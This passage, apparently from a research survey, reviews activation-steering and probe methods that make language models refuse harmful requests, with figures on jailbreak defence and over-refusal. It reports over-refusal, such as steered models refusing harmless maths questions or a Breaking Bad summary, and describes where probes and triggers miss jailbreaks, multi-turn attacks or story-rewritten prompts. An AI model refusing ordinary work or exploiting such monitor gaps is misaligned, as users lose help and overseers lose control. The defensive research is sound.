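A more serious problem is that every input has nearest neighbours, even one that resembles nothing in the store. In *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Cho and Kweon (2026) built a K-CAST trigger that decides at each token whether to steer, and used it on questions about logical fallacies. The stored examples were short concluding sentences, which the classifier separated well (a score of 0.88). But the text of the task looked different, and the trigger fired on 98% of its tokens. This was in effect unconditional steering, and made both models worse at the task. A store of English examples could fail in the same way in other languages, since the nearest neighbours of an Amharic request would still be English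 prompts, however distant.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

An encoder computes the feature values z from h. A decoder multiplies each value by its direction d and adds up the results. Training makes the sum as close to h as possible while allowing only a few values to be nonzero. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for something recognisable, and they check this by looking at the texts that activate it most.

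Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, trained one autoencoder for each of the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B-Base. Each activation has 2,560 numbers, and each autoencoder has 20,480 features, of which about 128 are active for a typical token. They trained each autoencoder on 350 million tokens of text, including 50 million from two safety datasets. The reconstructions miss about 11% of the variance in the activations.

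The REINS-Gate trigger averages each feature over the prompt's tokens, giving a list of about 655,000 values across all layers. Calibration subtracts the average list for harmless prompts from the average list for harmful ones and keeps only the 256 entries with the largest differences. The gate opens if the cosine similarity between a new prompt's list and this pattern reaches a threshold. The threshold is set so that the gate opens for as many harmful calibration prompts as possible, but for no more than 10% of the harmless ones. Unlike CAST's F1 criterion, this rule does not depend on the proportion of harmful prompts in the calibration set.

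Ding and colleagues tested the gate on GUISE, their own dataset of 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. In one, the manager of a film's crowdfunding campaign asks how to make illicit money look like small donations. Each request has a safe counterpart on the same subject. On prompts kept out of calibration, the gate opened for 99.3% of the harmful requests, 3.5% of all harmless prompts and 4.33% of the safe counterparts. The counterparts are probably easier to distinguish from the harmful requests than their shared subjects suggest. Those printed in the paper are all shorter than the harmful requests, and several are plain questions with no role or story, so the gate could have responded partly to length and style.

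When the gate opens, REINS suppresses features that support the harmful answer and strengthens features associated with refusal. The model then refused 62.7% of the harmful requests but still gave harmful answers to 26.7%. The intervention is therefore weaker than the trigger here, unlike in CAST on Hermes 2 Pro, where the trigger was the weaker part. On the safe counterparts, the gate cut REINS's refusal rate from 22.33% to 4.67%, close to the unsteered model's 3.67%.

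Running all 32 encoders takes about 1.7 billion multiplications per prompt token, compared with about 4 billion for the model itself. Computing only the 256 selected features would take far fewer, if the cosine also used only those. Ding and colleagues do not compare the gate with a linear probe on the raw activations, so it is unclear whether a trigger needs the autoencoders. Their intervention also uses the autoencoders, because it works on the same features.

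### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, a direction computed from the two groups could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them using harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction group mainly by whether the request is harmful, while those at the chat template's last token, just before the answer, group mainly by whether the model will refuse.

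They then tested the two directions by steering models on a "reply inversion task", in which the model reads an instruction and a question about whether that instruction is harmful, then answers "Certainly" or "No". Refusals usually sound like "No", but here "No" means that the instruction is harmless. Adding the harmfulness direction made models judge harmless instructions to be harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to leave that judgement unchanged, although it makes models refuse in ordinary use. These results suggest that the two directions represent different things.

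Zhao and colleagues point out that the refusal direction is often used to detect harm. A trigger based on it will tend not to fire when the model is about to comply with a harmful request, which is when steering is needed. It will also tend to fire on harmless requests that the model was about to refuse by mistake. It is better to use the harmfulness direction for the trigger and the refusal direction for steering, as CAST tries to do by computing its two vectors from different kinds of prompts.

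Zhao and colleagues built a harmfulness detector, Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with those typical of harmful and harmless requests. Across several jailbreak methods (ways of wording a request to get around a model's refusals), it matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. However, according to *HARC* (2026), jailbreaks suppress both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model starts to answer.

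A direction that makes an accurate trigger may also be useless for steering. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model is likely to state something false, but steering did not correct the errors in any of the seven models. Cho and Kweon found a direction that separates valid from invalid conclusions with 82% accuracy at the best layer, but adding it changed the models' answers about as much as adding a random direction of the same length.

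### ALTSTEER and constructive alternatives

In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) deliberately detect refusal to improve what a model writes when it refuses. Llama-3.1-8B often gives a bare refusal such as "I can't answer that", and they want it to explain the problem and suggest something safe.

The refusal vector is the model's average activation on harmful prompts it refuses minus its average activation on harmful prompts it answers. Because both groups are harmful, the subtraction should cancel most of what harmful requests have in common. The trigger takes the cosine between this vector and the final token's activation at every layer, and fires if the average across layers is above zero.

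The intervention adds the refusal vector and an alternative vector, which is the difference between refusals with an explanation and bare refusals, after removing its component along the refusal vector. The strengths change with the number i of tokens generated so far:

refusal strength = r(1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = a(1 + √(i/T))

T is the maximum length of the answer, 512 tokens. For Llama, r = 1.5 and a = 1. The refusal strength starts at 1.5, falls to 0.75 after 128 tokens and reaches zero at 512. Over the same points, the alternative strength rises from 1 to 1.5 and then to 2, so the answer should begin as a refusal and shift towards offering help.

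On four sets of harmful prompts, the share of Llama's answers that included an explanation or alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%. Among those answers, the share that leaked harmful information also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Multiplying these shares gives the proportion of all answers that did both, which rose from about 2% to 13%. Qwen2.5-7B already offered alternatives 89.8% of the time and gained almost nothing.

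ALTSTEER did not make either model refuse noticeably more often. On the largest set, Llama refused 74.9% of the harmful prompts without steering and 73.8% with it. This is expected, because the trigger checks for an existing inclination to refuse. ALTSTEER is therefore a poor choice for languages in which the model rarely refuses.

The trigger's threshold of zero needs no tuning, but Kwon and colleagues' tests on Qwen show how little room there is around it.

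| Threshold | Harmful prompts on which it fires | Firings that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 96.7% | 41.1% |
| 0 | 80.6% | 98.9% |
| 0.1 | 59.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 100% |

A trigger that fired on every prompt in this test would have been correct 39.4% of the time, so the trigger is close to useless with a threshold of −0.1. If a change of language raised every score by 0.1, a threshold of zero would perform just as badly.

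### Which tokens to read

ALTSTEER reads only the final prompt token, which takes little compute. The final token can draw on the whole request through attention, but the trigger depends on attention having carried the relevant information to that token. Kwon and colleagues ran a small test of this by putting a harmless exchange on a related topic before each harmful request. The trigger fired on 89.5% of the requests, compared with 93.0% without the earlier exchange. Much longer contexts might weaken the signal further.

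CAST and REINS-Gate average over all prompt tokens, which can hide a short harmful passage. If 20 tokens score 5 and the other 99,980 score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score instead would catch the passage, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off the trigger about 59% of the time.

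Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both problems using probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes below on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, where a harmful request might appear alongside several code repositories. The harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
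|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest score for each of 20 learned directions, added up | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest weighted average over 10 neighbouring tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The last probe, which was selected for further experiments, works best because a short window keeps the signal concentrated and averaging within it removes isolated high scores. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources.

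A trigger can also use the generated text, which helps when the prompt hides its purpose. REINS uses generated text to choose which features to suppress. It lets the unsteered model write up to 32 tokens of an answer, identifies the features that support that text and suppresses them in a second attempt. The user never sees the first attempt but has to wait for it. A trigger that checks the answer as it is generated avoids the extra pass, but it can fire only after the model has started to write something harmful.

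### Probes in deployed systems

Google has deployed probes in Gemini based on work by Kramár and colleagues, who chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare, but a false alarm on a harmless question about security counts less than a missed attack. CAST's F1 criterion has no such weights.

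They also tested a cascade with two thresholds. It accepts prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends those in between to a language model to classify. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. The probe alone missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

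*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines linear probes with separate classifier models. Classifiers that need little compute check all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. The system uses a fortieth of the compute of an earlier design that ran a compute-intensive classifier on every exchange, and it refuses 0.05% of production traffic. The paper's abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reports a smaller reduction in compute, by a factor of 5.4, and a refusal rate of 0.036%. That abstract presents the probes as a further experiment, so the two sets of figures probably describe different systems.

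These papers offer little evidence about transfer across languages. Kramár and colleagues' nine test sets cover changes in length, number of turns and style of attack, but none isolates a change of language. Anthropic's refusal rates combine all its traffic, so a language with little traffic could have a much higher refusal rate without noticeably changing the overall rate.

Deployed probes also differ from CAST in what they trigger. They block a request, stop an answer or ask for a second opinion, but they don't change the activations. Similarly, *Undercurrent* (2026), a software library for running probes on live models, lets a probe's result either stop the answer or be logged. Blocking avoids the garbled text that strong steering can produce, and it doesn't need a behaviour vector that works in the user's language. Steering one request is also awkward on a busy server, which processes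 many users' requests in the same pass and would have to change the activations for one request without affecting the others.

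## Steering whose strength depends on the input

CAST's switch is all or nothing, so two prompts with almost the same score can get opposite treatment, and a mildly suspicious request gets as much steering as a blatant one. Several newer methods replace the switch with a strength computed from the activation:

h′ = h + s(h)v

In CAST, s(h) is either 0 or α. In a graded method it can take any value in a range.

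### A linear gate with a fixed direction

The simplest graded strength is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant:

s(h) = w · h + b

In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) apply this formula at every layer and token. They keep the direction v fixed and learn only w and b by training the steered model to reproduce ten example answers.

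Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = −2. An activation of (5, 4) gets a strength of 2.5 and moves to (6.5, 6). An activation of (2, 1) gets a strength of −0.5, so it moves slightly in the opposite direction, to (1.7, 0.6). Because the sign can change from token to token, the method can make one field of a structured answer more positive in tone and another more negative.

Hsu and colleagues compared learned and fixed strengths on 11 tasks, using the same directions for both. Learned strengths raised the average success rate from 65.1% to 86.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 73.8% to 83.6% on Llama-3.1-8B, though Llama's gain shrank to 1.6 points when the direction was a plain difference of averages. The largest gains came from tasks such as step-by-step arithmetic, where the average over four models rose from 42% to 76%. Steering towards refusal gained nothing (94.5% against 95.0%), because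 a fixed strength already worked. A gate for refusal should mainly help by leaving other requests unaffected. However, in a separate test of side effects on the other tasks, learned and fixed strengths did about equally well.

The learned strength can also make up for a poor direction. With a random direction, Qwen succeeded 32.0% of the time at a fixed strength and 72.4% with learned strengths, which is more than the proper direction achieved at a fixed strength. Random directions also improved greatly on the other three models, though not that far. Successful steering of this kind is therefore weak evidence that v represents the intended concept, since much of the information about the task may be in w.

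### AdaSteer

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, compute the strength from two measurements of the prompt. (They are a different team from the one that separated harmfulness from refusal in the previous section.) Both measurements start from μ, the average activation of harmful prompts that the model answers:

- r = average(refused harmful prompts) − μ
- q = average(answered harmless prompts) − μ

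The first is a refusal direction. The second runs from harmful to harmless, although Zhao and colleagues call it a harmfulness direction. Each prompt has a position along both, and each position sets a strength through a straight line:

λ_r = w_r (h − μ) · r + b_r

λ_c = w_c (h − μ) · q + b_c

h′ = h + λ_r r + λ_c u

Here u is a vector that pushes the model towards compliance. To fit the first line, Zhao and colleagues took harmful prompts that the model answers, increased the steering until the model refused, and recorded the strength each prompt required. Prompts further from the refusal side required stronger steering. The researchers fitted the second line the same way, using harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses and the steering strength required to make it answer each one.

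For jailbreaks made with AutoDAN, which searches automatically for effective wordings, AdaSteer applied an average refusal strength of 0.22 and compliance strength of 0.03 to Llama-3.1-8B. For ordinary instructions, the values were 0.09 and 0.22. AdaSteer therefore steers even harmless prompts slightly towards refusal and relies on the compliance term to cancel the effect. Without that term, Llama's compliance on harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell from 97.8% to 74.4%.

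The method is simpler than its two directions suggest. The paper defines u as the projection of q onto r, in the form u = (r · q)r, so both terms move the activation along the same line:

h′ = h + [λ_r + λ_c (r · q)] r

If the software follows this definition, AdaSteer uses the second direction only for measuring, and its total steering strength is again a linear function of the activation.

Across seven types of jailbreak, AdaSteer raised the share of attacks that fail (the defence success rate) from 38.1% to 91.9% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 41.4% to 91.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.3% to 85.9% on Gemma-2-9B. CAST reached 63.4%, 42.0% and 34.1% on the same models. One of the seven types uses low-resource languages, which a later section covers. AdaSteer also raised compliance with harmless prompts on Llama and Gemma, but lowered it from 95.0% to 91.1% on Qwen. Part of its lead over CAST may come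 from tuning, since Zhao and colleagues adjusted AdaSteer on a small set of jailbreaks but describe CAST as separating only plain harmful requests from harmless ones.

### AlphaSteer and the null space

AdaSteer cancels unwanted steering after adding it. *AlphaSteer* describes a way to avoid adding it in the first place. The method multiplies the activation by a learned matrix Δ and adds the result:

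h′ = h + λΔh

The matrix should make Δh close to zero for benign activations and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones.

The first condition relies on the null space of the benign activations, which is the set of vectors x for which x · h = 0 for every benign h. Suppose the benign activations are (2, 1) and (4, 2), which lie on one line through the origin. The null space is then the perpendicular line through the origin, made up of all multiples of (−1, 2). For example, (−1, 2) · (4, 2) = −4 + 4 = 0.

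Now suppose there are two harmful activations, (1, 3) and (3, 4), and the refusal vector is r = (0, 5). Multiplying (−1, 2) by 0.2 gives w = (−0.2, 0.4), which is still in the null space. The dot product w · h is 1 for both harmful activations and 0 for both benign ones. The matrix Δ that computes (w · h)r has the rows (0, 0) and (−1, 2), so it maps both harmful activations to (0, 5) and both benign ones to (0, 0). A new benign activation slightly off the line, at (2, 1.5), has w · h = 0.2, so it gets a fifth of the refusal vector.

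Activations from a large set of benign prompts vary at least a little in every direction, so their exact null space contains nothing useful. AlphaSteer therefore treats benign activations as zero in the directions where they are smallest. It then finds Δ by least squares, with a penalty on large entries. Treating small activations as zero makes the protection approximate, and it covers only the kinds of benign prompt in the sample.

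The full matrix has millions of entries, but because every harmful prompt has the same target r, the least-squares solution always has the form in the example, Δh = (w · h)r. AlphaSteer is thus a linear gate with b = 0 and a fixed direction. It differs from Hsu and colleagues' gate in how w is chosen.

AlphaSteer was tested against seven jailbreak methods, six of which were also in AdaSteer's tests. It raised defence success from 48.0% to 91.9% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 20.6% to 97.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 24.7% to 98.2% on Gemma-2-9B. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt blocked more attacks, but Llama then answered only 4.0% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a test of over-refusal. Llama answered 91.2% with AlphaSteer and 92.4% without steering. AlphaSteer kept accuracy on two mathematics tests within three percentage points of the unsteered models, but accuracy fell to zero with CAST,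 a failure the next section examines.

### A gate for every token

Linear strengths have no upper limit, so an unusual activation can get an extreme push. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, avoid this by using a probe's probability, g(h), as the strength:

h′ = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h)

Here, T is any steering method. If T adds λv to h, the formula becomes h′ = h + g(h)λv, so the steering strength is between 0 and λ. The conditional method, DSAS for short, computes g separately at every steered layer and for every token, including those in the response. Unlike CAST, it can therefore start steering partway through a response.

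Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the probes on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. With so few examples and thousands of dimensions, a probe can separate the two groups by chance, so they first used PCA to reduce each activation to five numbers. They trained on the average activation of each sentence because they had no labels for single tokens. The probes still worked fairly well on single tokens. Within toxic posts, the gate ranked the words people had marked as toxic above other words with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.76.

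The comparison uses each method at the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by more than 3%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The table gives the toxicity of the answers in percent. The unconditional method is a difference of averages, and the last column adds the DSAS gate to it.

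| Model | No steering | Unconditional | CAST | With DSAS gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.50 | 13.67 | 11.46 | 8.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.53 | 4.51 | 14.07 | 3.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.39 | 14.19 | 11.13 | 9.79 |

On Gemma, CAST lowered toxicity by only about a quarter. Its binary trigger often blocked steering altogether, so most of the prompts that needed the vector never received it, and increasing the strength did not help. The model's general abilities hardly changed, for the same reason. On Qwen 2.5 7B, CAST cut toxicity by 62% while MMLU accuracy stayed at 74%. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest that larger models give CAST more information. They also note that answering an MMLU question takes a single token, and that DSAS had the better trade-off when the models generated longer text.

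The F1 scores from CAST's grid search, 72.8% for Gemma and 70.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B, did not predict this difference. If the search used equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic sentences, as CAST normally does, a trigger that fired on everything would score 66.7%. All three CAST triggers were therefore weak, so CAST's results on Gemma do not show that every binary trigger would fail there. DSAS also replaced the cosine similarity detector with a trained probe and decided once per token instead of once per prompt. Any of these changes could explain its lead.

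The comparison of DSAS with AlphaSteer has a similar problem. DSAS left less toxicity than AlphaSteer in all three models, which Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues attribute to overfitting caused by AlphaSteer's large matrix. But that matrix amounts to a single vector w, so the small sample is a more likely cause. From a few dozen non-toxic sentences, AlphaSteer can identify only a few dozen of the directions that harmless text uses, so it cannot protect the rest.

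Hsu and colleagues also tested the DSAS gate and found it no better on average than a fixed strength. The gate scored 75.4% against 73.8% for the fixed strength on Llama-3.1-8B, and 49.0% against 51.3% on the smallest model. This is consistent with the toxicity results. The gate can only reduce the strength, which is useful for prompts that should not be steered, and Hsu and colleagues' main test contained no such prompts.

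When a DSAS probe learns nothing useful, its output stays near 0.5, so DSAS steers every prompt at about half strength. For toxic prompts, this failure is milder than CAST's on Gemma, but harmless prompts are steered too.

Training the gate and the intervention together lowered toxicity further on Gemma, to between 0.9% and 1.6% with the strongest underlying method, but made little difference or did worse on the Qwen models. A later section covers jointly trained gates in other languages.

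### Several kinds of harm at once

The methods described so far use one steering direction, but a request can be harmful in more than one way, for example by asking for private data to commit fraud. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAM-Steer, which gives each of seven categories of harm its own direction and risk score.

For each category k, Wang and colleagues average the activations of safe and unsafe examples and scale both averages to length 1. These are the prototypes. The margin measures how much closer a new activation is to the unsafe one:

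m_k = cos(h, unsafe prototype) − cos(h, safe prototype)

The risk score w_k is zero up to a boundary set using safe examples, then rises linearly to 1 as the margin grows. CAM-Steer removes the component along the activation h from each category's safety direction, then adds up the results, weighting each by its category's risk score. The combined direction d is therefore orthogonal to h.

Instead of adding d, the method rotates the activation towards it by an angle θ:

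h′ = |h| (cos θ · h/|h| + sin θ · d)

θ = (highest risk score) × (average of the categories' maximum angles, weighted by risk)

Suppose privacy has a risk of 0.8 and a maximum angle of 30 degrees, fraud has a risk of 0.4 and a maximum angle of 15 degrees, and all other risks are zero. The weighted average angle is 25 degrees, and multiplying it by 0.8 gives θ = 20 degrees. With h = (3, 4) and d = (0.8, −0.6), the rotated activation is about (4.19, 2.73). Its length is still 5, whereas adding a vector at right angles would have lengthened it. The rotation happens at one layer and only at the prompt's last token, so it adds almost no computing time.

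CAM-Steer raised Llama-3.1-8B's defence success from 72.4% to 92.7% on 1,400 harmful prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails. Unconditional steering reached 87.1%, but it lowered the score on XSTest's harmless questions to 85.0%, compared with 96.0% for CAM-Steer. CAM-Steer's advantage was smaller on prompts that combined two to five kinds of harm, which it was designed to handle. On these prompts, it raised Qwen3-8B's defence success from 83.3% to 88.9%, while an earlier method given the correct harm categories reached 87.3%.

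The gate's selectivity varied between models. On six tests of general ability, it steered none of the inputs for Qwen3-8B, 3.8% for Llama and 16.2% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma's scores held up anyway, probably because most of the unwanted rotations were small. A binary trigger with the same false alarms would have applied the full rotation each time.

### Binary and graded designs compared

Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring the benefit of graded strength on its own. When they replaced CAM-Steer's variable angle with a fixed one and kept the other parts, defence success fell by 4.8 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.6 on Llama and 1.0 on Gemma. The variable angle is therefore useful, but its benefit is much smaller than the gaps between CAST and the graded methods in most of these papers. Better detectors and more careful tuning probably explain much of the remaining difference.

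The published comparisons are hard to reconcile. The table gives defence success on Llama-3.1-8B in percent.

| Test prompts | No steering | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer | CAM-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaSteer's jailbreaks | 38.1 | 63.4 | 91.9 | – | – |
| AlphaSteer's jailbreaks | 48.0 | 80.6 | – | 91.9 | – |
| BeaverTails | 72.4 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 77.1 | 92.7 |

In each row, the newly proposed method performs best. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer both do worse on BeaverTails than unconditional steering, and CAST does worse than no steering. Baseline results also vary between tests. CAST on Gemma-2-9B blocked 8% of attacks using AIM, a well-known role-play jailbreak, in the AdaSteer tests and 91% in the AlphaSteer tests.

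*PatchBench* independently tests unconditional steering, CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer. For each of four models, it starts with 50 harmful requests that the model answered. For each request, it adds 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless prompts that share the request's structure or alarming words. Some interventions blocked most of the harmful variants but also made the models refuse many of the harmless prompts, while MMLU accuracy barely changed. Good scores on general knowledge or mathematics are therefore a poor guide to whether a model refuses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

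There are also reasons to prefer an on/off switch to variable-strength steering. When CAST's trigger does not fire, the answer is identical to the unmodified model's. The same is true of CAM-Steer when its risk scores are exactly zero, but a DSAS gate always steers a little. Refusing is also close to a yes-or-no decision, so a model steered at half the usual strength may still answer a borderline harmful request.

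A graded strength also needs calibration, because the constant b acts as a threshold. If a change of wording or language lowered w · h by 2, the strength in the linear example above would fall from 2.5 to 0.5, a fifth of the intended value.

### Writing selective refusal into the weights

Editing a model's weights is another way to make an addition depend on the input. Changing a weight matrix W by ΔW adds ΔW·x to its output for every input x, and this needs no extra software while the model runs. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) use this method in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* to make models refuse one category of request at a time.

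They first look for the parts of the MLPs that matter most for refusing. They run the model on a harmful prompt followed by the opening of a refusal, then on the same prompt followed by the opening of a compliant answer, and estimate how much each MLP output channel contributes to the difference. They keep the top 15% or 20% of channels, which hold less than 5% of the model's weights. Then they train two copies of the model, one to refuse the harmful prompts and one to comply, and let only the selected weights change. The difference between the copies is added to the original weights θ₀:

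θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ_refuse − θ_comply)

The tests used Lee and colleagues' five categories. For crime, the edit raised refusals on Llama-3.1-8B from 42.2% to 83.6% of harmful prompts and from 1.2% to 2.6% of harmless ones. CAST did about as well on this model, with refusals of 81.8% of harmful prompts and 1.8% of harmless ones. On Gemma-3-4B the edit was clearly better, with 90.8% and 2.8% against CAST's 78.4% and 19.4%. Results were weaker for requests for legal opinions, of which the edited Llama refused only 42.6%.

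Choosing the channels seems to matter. Training all the MLP output weights gave Llama a similar refusal rate for crime (86.0%) but raised over-refusal to 15.4%. But editing the lowest-ranked channels still raised refusals to 65.0% with no extra over-refusal, so editing channels outside the selected set can also strengthen refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed.

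The edit is less specific than a CAST condition. On SORRY-Bench, the Llama model edited for crime also refused every prompt in the legal group, up from 65%, and 97.5% of those in the sexual group, up from 67.5%. This is useful if the operator wants all of these refused, but not if the aim was to restrict only one category. Scores on general knowledge and arithmetic barely changed, but Llama's score on an instruction-following test fell by up to 8.5 points.

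An operator who edits the weights also gives up control over individual requests. With CAST, the operator can set different thresholds for different users, turn the trigger off, or log its score to see why the model refused. An edited model has no separate threshold or score. Changing α means deploying another version of the model for everyone, and an α that suits English also applies to every other language.

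## How triggers misfire on unfamiliar English prompts

Developers choose a trigger's direction and threshold using a sample of prompts. The trigger can then fail in two ways on other kinds of prompts, even when all the prompts are in English.

One possibility is that all scores fall by the same amount on a new kind of prompt, as in the first section's example, so the trigger stops firing. Lowering the threshold by that amount fixes the problem completely.

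The other possibility is that the score tracks wording or subject matter instead of harm. If many harmful prompts in the sample mentioned malware and no harmless ones did, the direction may partly detect the topic of malware. A harmless question about malware could then score as high as a harmful one, and no threshold would separate them. AUROC helps tell the two faults apart because it falls only when harmful and harmless scores overlap more.

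Both faults occur in English, so a trigger's failure in another language is evidence of a language problem only if the same trigger passes an equally hard test in English.

### CAST on mathematics questions

*AlphaSteer* reports the most severe misfire. It compares its null-space method with CAST on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Each model answered 100 questions from each set. The table gives accuracy in percent as GSM8K / MATH500.

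| Model | No steering | Refusal vector on every prompt | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81 / 45 | 65 / 37 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96 / 67 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79 / 44 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With CAST, the three models got none of the 600 answers right. To find out why, the researchers plotted CAST's scores for Llama. The trigger fired on scores below the threshold, and most of the mathematics questions scored below it, so CAST steered the model towards refusing them as if they were harmful.

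CAST's grid search could not prevent this. It looks for the threshold that best separates a set of harmful prompts from a set of harmless ones. Suppose the harmful prompts score about 0.03 and the harmless ones about 0.06, so the search sets the trigger to fire below 0.045. Mathematics questions resemble neither set and might score 0.01. The trigger would fire on all of them, but the search's F1 score would be unaffected because the sample contained no mathematics. As noted earlier, triggers that fire on low scores are especially prone to misfiring in this way.

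The misfiring trigger does not fully explain the zeros. Llama still solved 65% and 37% of the questions when the researchers added their own refusal vector to every prompt. Even if CAST fired on every question, its intervention must have lowered accuracy more than that vector did, perhaps because it was too strong.

CAST also lowered scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, from 50% for the unsteered models to between 25% and 31%. For example, Llama with CAST declined to summarise the plot of the television series *Breaking Bad*. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, which contain alarming words, the models with CAST still complied with 76% to 94%. This was at most 6 points less than without steering, so a developer who checked only XSTest would have missed the failure on ordinary requests.

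These results seem to contradict those of Lee and colleagues, whose seven CAST models refused only 1.8% to 6.8% of harmless prompts. But those prompts came from Alpaca in both training and testing, so the low rates are a fair estimate for similar requests and give little information about others. This difference in prompts explains the mathematics result better than the AlpacaEval one, since AlpacaEval also consists largely of everyday requests. The version of CAST in the *AlphaSteer* tests may instead have been poorly tuned.

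*PatchBench* supports that suspicion. It tuned CAST on separate validation prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B's score then fell by only 0.07 percentage points on MMLU, a test that includes several mathematics subjects. Unconditional steering lowered the same model's score by 6.20 points, so CAST's trigger probably fired on few of the questions. CAST's failure on mathematics therefore seems avoidable with the right layer, threshold and direction of comparison.

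*AlphaSteer*'s method had an advantage because its sample of about 14,000 benign prompts included 900 mathematics problems, but removing them lowered its accuracy by at most 4 points on any model. Sample size mattered more. With only 3,000 benign prompts, Llama's compliance on XSTest fell from 91.2% to 58%. One precaution for CAST is to include many kinds of harmless prompt in the grid search, so that it can reject layers where any of them falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

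### Thresholds that do not carry over

Replacing the model can also disturb a trigger, even when the language stays the same. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on examples produced with its larger R1 model.

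The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs its harmless prompts with 200 harmful ones that use the same alarming words. For example, it includes prompts about how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. Tsatsos always tested the probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data.

The successors' harmfulness directions had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes ranked prompts about as well as before. Their AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors.

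A probe that points 35 degrees away from the best direction still keeps cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation between the two groups. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, AUROC would fall only from 0.93 to about 0.89. The measured drop was similar on the reasoning model based on Llama, where the rotation was 35 degrees. A newly trained probe reached 0.930 and the transferred one 0.897.

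Thresholds transferred much less well. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts, then tried it on 655 toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. It caught only 19% to 34% of them, depending on the model, because they scored lower than XSTest's harmful prompts.

The probes also have a default threshold, the point where the estimated probability of harm is one half. At this threshold, the share of prompts flagged on the base models depended heavily on their source:

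| Prompts | Flagged as harmful |
|---|---|
| OR-Bench, toxic | 59–81% |
| OR-Bench, harmless but alarming | 29–42% |
| Alpaca, ordinary instructions | 0–3% |

The same probe can therefore have a false-alarm rate near zero or near 40%, depending on which harmless prompts a researcher picks. The Alpaca figures are similar to the over-refusal rates Lee and colleagues reported for CAST on Alpaca prompts.

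When Tsatsos moved the probes to the reasoning models, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts. AUROC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042 in either direction, so the probes ranked prompts about as well as before but raised many more false alarms.

A new threshold would not fix every error on OR-Bench, because harmful and harmless scores overlapped more than on XSTest. The base models' AUROC was 0.669 to 0.840, well below the XSTest figures. A classifier using only short character sequences from the text reached 0.640, close to the Llama probe's 0.669. OR-Bench's labels come from automatic moderation, so some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements about what counts as harmful.

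The ranking also varies between sets of malicious prompts. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests probes on nine datasets, each time leaving the test dataset out of training. On Llama, AUROC was 0.98 for AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, but 0.81 for HarmBench, another such set. Many studies of harmfulness directions use AdvBench, so their figures may be somewhat too high.

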